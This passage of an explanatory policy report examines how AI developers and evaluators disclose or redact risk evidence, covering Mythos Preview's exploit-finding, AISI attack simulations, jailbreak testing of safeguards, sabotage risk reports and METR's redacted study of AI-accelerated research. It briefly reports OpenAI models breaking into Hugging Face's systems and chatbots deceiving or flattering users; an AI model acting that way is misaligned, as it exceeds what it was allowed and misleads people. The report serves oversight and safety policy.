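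Patches do not remove the danger completely, because some users never install them and attackers can study a patch to learn which flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also exploit flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched.

To partly offset the secrecy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of various findings it withheld. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string, and even a tiny change to the file changes the string. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company has not altered the document.

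A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document by a certain date, but not that the flaw was real or serious. A company could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the ten that turned out well. Anthropic (2026) makes this harder by keeping a public ledger in which withdrawn entries stay visible. The ledger reveals each finding in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
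|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers | The hash and the date of the entry |
| After it notifies them | Also the status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the name of the software and the type of flaw |

Anthropic has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. The true number of patches may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with its reports.

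They will soon have less time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the usual deadline for the most serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, where it previously waited 45. In the invented example, that would double the number of exposed servers from 125,000 to 250,000. The likely reason for the change is that attackers with good models may find the same flaws themselves, so that secrecy protects users for less time. Ana and Ben disagreed about the same thing when they estimated whether a criminal group would discover a technique unaided. (Anthropic has a separate policy for redacting its own risk reports.)

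### The PHP leak

Coordinated disclosure depends on everyone involved keeping quiet until the patch is ready. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that word of two critical flaws in PHP leaked in October 2026, one day before the planned announcement. Many websites run on PHP, a programming language, and the flaws let an attacker take over a server without logging in.

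PHP released its patches on 21 October. By then, several security companies had detected attempts to exploit the flaws, and sample attack code had appeared (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Much wider activity began shortly after the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch, and whether it had installed. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

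Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, before the reported leak. The attacker may have heard about the flaws early or found them independently. In the second case, perfect secrecy would not have protected every server until the patch came out.

*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the flaws set off mass patching around the world. The patches were almost ready when the information leaked, so operators soon had something to install. If it had leaked a month earlier, they might have had to choose between taking their websites offline and leaving them open to attack.

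PHP's developers treated a third flaw differently, acknowledging it publicly but leaving the repair for a routine release because an attack would require "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). Maintainers do not have to keep an unrepaired flaw secret if the danger is small enough.

### Project Glasswing and the general release

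Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let them find and repair flaws in their own systems before other companies had similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

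*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted the model largely because it could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. The restriction was a form of tiered access to the model itself, not just to a document about it. This was easier to arrange than the plan to share the H5N1 papers. Partners used the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, so Anthropic could cut off a customer who misused it, whereas the US government could not have taken back Fouchier's methods from a scientist who had already read them.

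The partners' findings were harder to control. Tech Brew reports that partners initially worked under confidentiality agreements, which they had requested. In May Anthropic loosened the agreements to let partners share important findings more widely. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had privately pressed for more sharing because most of them were outside the programme.

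Anthropic also chose the members. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet its security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These are sensible criteria for choosing the first two hundred organisations, but *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. A small hospital outside the project could benefit from a member's patches to its old software, but it could not use the model to check its own systems.

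The restriction on models of this class lasted about nine weeks. Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but on 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic later suspended access to both new models, then restored it.

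Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly this happened. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it announced that its safeguards were ready. The work was presumably well advanced by 2 June, but readers of its statement that day had no way to know that.

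Anthropic published some evidence for its change of mind. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of request. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic admitted that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them.

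The decision rested on these safeguards because much of the world's software still had unpatched flaws. Of 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May, only 75 had patches. But a much longer restriction might not have given defenders much more time, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels.

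### What outsiders could check

Governments and independent researchers could test only part of Anthropic's claim. AISI had access to Mythos Preview before the announcement and published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

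The harder tests were simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One of them, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did considerably better, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports:

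| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

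The two versions also caused confusion. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found some merit in this argument for the earlier version, but found that Glasswing partners had received the stronger one. Labelling every score with the model version would have prevented much of this argument without helping an attacker.

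Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. To measure skill at exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was real and large.

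Much of the jump came from AISI's simulations and three benchmarks. The benchmarks were not wholly independent of Anthropic, which had created one and supported the development of the other two. AISI's results are the most independent, because a government body designed and ran the tests.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to have old and new models search the same software with equal budgets.

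The closest thing to such a test came from curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE also claimed that small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be much easier than discovering it. Epoch AI thought the main improvement in this area was probably that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves reviewers time.

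Even so, the model often overrated the flaws it found. In April Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By 22 May reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as rated. The two samples may have differed, but the second was almost nine times larger. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the second result, since outsiders could not have discovered the overrating while the reports were secret.

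Critics wanted Anthropic to publish more. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked the ledger about three weeks after it opened. Ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline, and the ledger left out a flaw that Anthropic had described in April. By November, Anthropic's public records included the missing flaw and 733 official identifiers for its findings. Schneier was right that readers had to take a lot on trust in May, but coordinated disclosure gave them a date by which they could demand more.

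None of these checks measured how much harm the model would do if criminals used it. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that Mythos was "a real technical advance", but that its known effects in the field did not justify the broader reaction. Epoch AI was more worried, and expected that wide access to such abilities would force software makers to issue patches much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

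### Flaws in AI models themselves

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has a clear owner and a specific fix, but many problems with AI models lack at least one of these. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, therefore treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026.

Transluce's policy counts a problem as a security vulnerability if it is clearly defined, malicious people could soon use it to cause harm, and it has a feasible technical fix. This includes the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other companies if the weakness might affect their models.

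Behavioural flaws include deceiving users, flattering them, or handling a mental-health crisis badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Sometimes nobody knows how to fix the behaviour, so delaying publication would achieve little. Secrecy may also hurt the public, because people who knew about the problem could choose a safer product. A criminal would gain little from learning that a chatbot flatters its users.

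Universal jailbreaks don't fit neatly into the first category. As with Gray Swan's failure rates, a 60-day wait works better for a single prompt that the developer can block than for a general finding that a model's safeguards are weak.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability fits neither category. A model that hacks well on request has no defect for its developer to repair, and according to Carlini and colleagues, the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at hacking also made it better at fixing software. Evaluators therefore cannot wait for a patch before describing the ability, as they can with a software flaw that the model found.

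Transluce may also withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about models with public weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. It also makes an exception for binding agreements with developers, including confidentiality agreements. Evaluators often need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model closely, so the best-informed evaluators may have the least freedom to publish their findings.

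## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's redacted assessment

METR accepted a limit of this kind to study Anthropic from the inside. In 2026 its staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was able to publish that conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

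Anthropic wanted to keep this evidence from other AI companies, not from terrorists or criminals. METR was assessing automated research and development (R&D), in which AI models do the work of AI researchers. This ability is not itself a weapon, but Anthropic warns in its own policy that it could make all the other dangerous abilities arrive very quickly. Voters and governments therefore need to know how advanced it is, and a competitor would like to know how Anthropic achieved it.

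### What Anthropic may redact

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. A system card accompanies a particular model, whereas a risk report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff can use, and gives its overall view of the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, lists four grounds for redacting the public version:

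- legal obligations, such as export controls, national-security rules and contracts with other organisations
- intellectual property, including training methods, trade secrets and other confidential business information
- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

The policy specifies that the reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so Anthropic can redact for a reason that isn't on the list. It will seldom need to, because the second reason, confidential business information, could cover almost anything an AI company knows about its own research. Only the third resembles the reasons people gave for redacting the H5N1 papers.

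Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version. It also aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justifications will often be very general. Even a vague label has some value, because readers who know that part of an argument is missing won't mistake the rest for the whole.

Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can check the public version against it, and a lightly redacted one with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. This makes it harder for the company to publish a seriously misleading version, but outside readers can't tell whether anyone objected.

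### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic says it will "work toward" outside review of its risk reports. Review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report.

A report counts as significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that a reasonable outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge from the public version whether they agreed with Anthropic. METR's November assessment would probably meet this definition if it were a risk report. The chief executive, the board, the officer who runs the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can each decide that a report meets the definition. All four are part of Anthropic's governance, so an outsider who thinks the company has hidden too much cannot force a review.

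The other condition is stricter. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which it can do in either of two ways. It might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has a long definition:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would otherwise have expected, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
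- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. Because these gains multiply, a year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

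A heavily redacted report on a model just short of the threshold therefore needs no outside review, although the trust can ask for one at any time. This gives Anthropic an awkward incentive, because it takes on an obligation if it decides that progress has doubled, but not if it decides on slightly less.

When review is compulsory, Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board, and it asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. Under the policy, Anthropic can withhold information from the reviewer only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the information is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer comments on whether the report contained enough information, how good its reasoning was, where the reviewer disagrees, and what would reduce the risk.

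The reviewer must also assess the redactions without revealing the redacted content. The assessment must describe the general nature and extent of the redactions, and say whether Anthropic's stated reasons are convincing and whether the redactions reasonably balance the company's interests against the public's. The reviewer must also disclose whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement with the report. This disclosure may be the most useful to readers. If a reviewer thinks the risk is higher than Anthropic does and says that a redacted passage is part of the reason, readers know that they can't settle the disagreement from the public version alone.

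McCaslin and colleagues proposed something similar for biology tests, with an independent body vouching for details that a developer left out. One weakness of Anthropic's version is that the company chooses its reviewer, subject to the trust's approval. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Few organisations both have the right expertise and can do without future access.

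### How METR's terms changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for about a year before the November assessment, on terms that changed several times.

| METR's publication | What METR saw | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other non-public material | METR discussed the redactions in the public version |
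| *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but could not edit the report |
| Review of the August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether it mattered |

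The practice began with a pilot, in which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions so the reviewers could compare them for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic again shared an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine its developers' work, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that the public version of the Opus 4.6 report lacked five passages.

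Full access did not always make a reviewer more confident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's general risk report for February that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic from the report alone.

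That is a good argument for outside review, and it also bears on how much redactions matter. Openness could not have made the survey's evidence stronger, but it let METR find the weakness and explain it to everyone else.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) dealt with the danger of AI agents acting on their own against the interests of the companies running them. It stated that, except where noted, no company had withheld anything else important to the evaluators' conclusions. Readers of a partly confidential report need a statement like this because otherwise they have to guess whether the hidden material would change their minds.

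The October terms look the worst as written. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review at all. Anthropic made no redactions, and after hearing its comments METR changed only minor wording and some methodology, but no conclusions. Still, a veto makes a favourable review harder to interpret, because the public would never see the reviews that a company had blocked. Anthropic's policy promises much more freedom to anyone doing a full external review. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct.

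On 14 October, METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment, which it cites as the basis for the November terms. The main change allowed METR to always tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic gave up its power over the whole review but kept a narrower power over non-public information.

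It then used the narrower power far more. In October the reviewers had read one document, most of which Anthropic had already published, so they had little to reveal. By November they had seen a great deal of internal data. Evaluators with more access usually have more to keep confidential, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

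Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let evaluators see the private information and publish their evidence and reasoning.

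The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

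METR's "employee-like" access had limits. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary on the assessment, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline particular requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. Even so, Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

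Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the published part of the calculation, METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score.

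| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.3 times the old rate, Anthropic would need about nine months to make what used to be a year's progress, and at 3 times it would need four. The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the main analysis look more certain than it is. Brinsa reports that METR got very different figures when it changed its assumption about how hard the tasks were, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

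METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR also warned that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and that Anthropic's models were nearing the maximum score on many of the tests.

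Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which is the only date available for some models. Nobody outside the company could have done this analysis without Anthropic's help.

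It is less clear how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply been increasing its computing power faster. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this figure subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

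METR also informally polled Anthropic's staff on Slack, where they answered with emoji. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is compatible with the company improving its models only twice as fast, because a researcher who can write the code for an experiment in ten minutes may still have to wait days for it to run, and then find that the idea didn't work.

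### The evidence METR could not show

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The published findings and withheld material divide roughly as follows.

| Subject | What METR could discuss | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | AI's estimated share, and the finding that faster growth in computing power was not responsible | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
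| What happens next | Early signs of AI working autonomously, and no sign of an obstacle that would prevent further acceleration | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same computing power by improving methods. A bottleneck is anything that holds up the whole process even when everything else gets faster, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

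The last row matters most for deciding what to do. If progress has doubled but will soon run into a bottleneck, governments have time to respond, but if nothing stands in the way, each generation of models could help build the next one even faster. Mowshowitz reads METR as concluding that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can see almost none of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

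Mowshowitz thinks the assessment implies that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what to make of it. If a redacted number had one obvious meaning, METR could report that meaning and readers would lose little. But other scientists are most likely to disagree with METR about ambiguous evidence, so that is the evidence they most need to see. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

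To help readers judge how far to rely on it, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. That admission is uncomfortable because Anthropic's policy relies on reviewers to say frankly when the company has redacted too much.

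### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's public message at the time was that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

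The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

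The public wording was accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2. Anthropic also believed it had probably overestimated the speed-up, which partly supports that wording. But someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have pictured a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the speed-up might already have passed 2.

It is hard to see what Anthropic protected by leaving this out. The sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2 contains no training method or trade secret. A competitor might learn from it that Anthropic was pulling ahead, but the public report had already disclosed that research was significantly faster. The sentence mattered to everyone else because a doubling of progress is part of Anthropic's own definition of a highly capable model.

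In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' assessment, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted by Mowshowitz).

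Cotra may be right, but the published numbers aren't enough to prove it. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained period before AI contributed much, partly so that a slow baseline doesn't cause a false alarm. METR thought its own baseline might have been slow. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, its next significantly redacted risk report will need a full external review.

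The August example also shows a gap in the redaction rules. If a company writes a blander sentence for the public version, instead of blacking out the original or noting that it is missing, readers can't tell that anything has changed, and it isn't clear that a duty to disclose redactions covers the change. An outside reviewer who reads both versions may be the only person who can notice the change and is free to report it.

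### Keeping secrets from competitors

Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. McCandlish accepted that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

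There is a real safety argument for withholding detailed evidence about automated research. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a company might cut its safety work short after learning that a competitor was ahead. The evidence could also speed up competitors' work, because a list of the bottlenecks Anthropic had found, and how much each one mattered, would help them decide where to spend their money. Anyone who fears that AI is advancing too fast to control should want to avoid that.

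The same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. A company that cared only about profit would have hidden the same information and could have given the same explanation. Anthropic's policy lists intellectual property and public safety as different grounds for redaction, so the company could at least label each redaction with the ground that applies. Readers might more readily accept a redaction that prevents harm than one that protects a commercial lead.

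The question about added harm applies here as it did to Ana and Ben. Publishing a discovery speeds up a competitor only if the competitor hasn't already made it. The largest AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and work on similar problems, so Anthropic's competitors may already know some of what it redacted. METR works with several of these companies and may be able to judge this better than most, but it probably couldn't explain how it knew without breaking confidentiality.

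This kind of secret also goes out of date, because a competitor gains little from a training method it has already overtaken. Anthropic could therefore promise to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, as it does with software flaws. But after a long delay, the evidence would also be too old to be useful to the public. Brinsa points out that if a model helps to build its successor, the period before disclosure may be the only time outsiders could still intervene.

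### Two arguments for openness

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued against this sort of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a piece written in a personal capacity about the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra thought it was premature for evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, as many people wanted, because most of the claims were too vague to verify. In Cotra's view, the field lacked evidence, and evaluators should go into companies to produce it, much as scientists would, and publish as much of it as they could.

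Cotra argued that this would help the companies. They find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail for others to copy the methods. Published evidence would also bring in scientists from outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but stand to gain much less from faster development. They might therefore accept different trade-offs between safety and speed.

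The argument that applies most directly to METR is that openness lets people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a lenient one, and a company can choose whichever evaluator is easiest on it. Cotra conceded that some redaction was unavoidable and that METR itself did not publish everything. It had withheld its prompts and code from its report on the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. But Cotra wrote that a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as METR could. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret its evidence that well.

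Anthropic could reply that Cotra wants companies to copy one another's safety methods, whereas it redacted information about making models more capable. That distinction holds for a technique that monitors an AI agent, because a competitor can adopt it without getting ahead, but not for automated research. Outsiders can't judge how close AI is to running its own development unless they know how fast the algorithms are improving and what is slowing them down, which is also what a competitor would most like to know.

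Paul Christiano, whose research centre set up the team that became METR, accepted this overlap but still argued for openness. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he wanted evaluators to publish their tasks, their results and detailed accounts of what models did well and badly, including some information about how to build better AI agents where they could not easily separate it from the results. He expected publication to speed up AI somewhat, but his "wild guess" was that its benefits were still five to ten times greater than the harm from the acceleration.

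The main benefit was that people would stop underestimating AI. A developer that thinks its model is weak will not protect it properly, and a government that thinks so will not regulate it. Christiano also thought the information would mostly reach people who lacked it, such as politicians and the public. Researchers at AI companies already have a good sense of the models' abilities because they use them every day.

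Christiano also argued that the harm from speeding up AI progress now could be offset by slower progress later. Suppose that publishing attracts investment that brings AI progress forward by one day. Some of that investment would have happened later anyway, so later progress slows a little, and Christiano guessed that this would return about half a day. He also guessed that a day would be worth twice as much later, when AI was more powerful and more people were working on its risks. The half-day gained would then be worth one of today's days, which cancels out the day lost. Christiano thought any figure from zero to nine-tenths of a day returned was reasonable, so his calculation could come out either way.

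Christiano's argument looks less favourable to openness in 2026. He would give up time early to gain time later, when it matters more. If AI is already speeding up AI research, that later period may have begun, and a day lost now would matter more. He was also writing mainly about models that people could already use and agents built on them, not about a company's unpublished training methods.

Christiano's argument about who learns what from publication has held up better. Suppose Anthropic published the full range of its estimates of how much faster its research had become, without describing the methods that sped it up. Competitors would learn roughly how far ahead it is, and legislators would get the number they need to decide whether to act, which they have no other way of getting. The argument therefore supports publishing such estimates much more strongly than it supports publishing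 details of those methods.

There is also a practical defence of what Anthropic did. No company had to let METR in on these terms, and Anthropic might have refused if it could not redact. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but thought them worth accepting if there would otherwise have been no report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also wrote that the company had revealed a lot in its August risk report that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Such an arrangement can be better than nothing and still leave the public with too little information, particularly if other companies come to treat it as the standard.

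### The request from Parliament

Legislators could read the full version of a redacted report without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knew, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. In Britain, a House of Commons committee tried asking for the information.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about METR's assessment and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called its findings serious. But White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, saying it was highly commercially sensitive and could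 accelerate other AI developers.

White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The commercial reason is easy to understand, but the concern about speeding up competitors is weaker when the person asking is a member of Parliament. The committee does not develop AI, so it could help Anthropic's competitors only if it published the evidence or let it leak. In 2012, officials let foreign experts read paper copies of the H5N1 manuscripts, which they handed back afterwards. White's letter did not offer the committee a similar arrangement.

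## The White House testing framework that was not published

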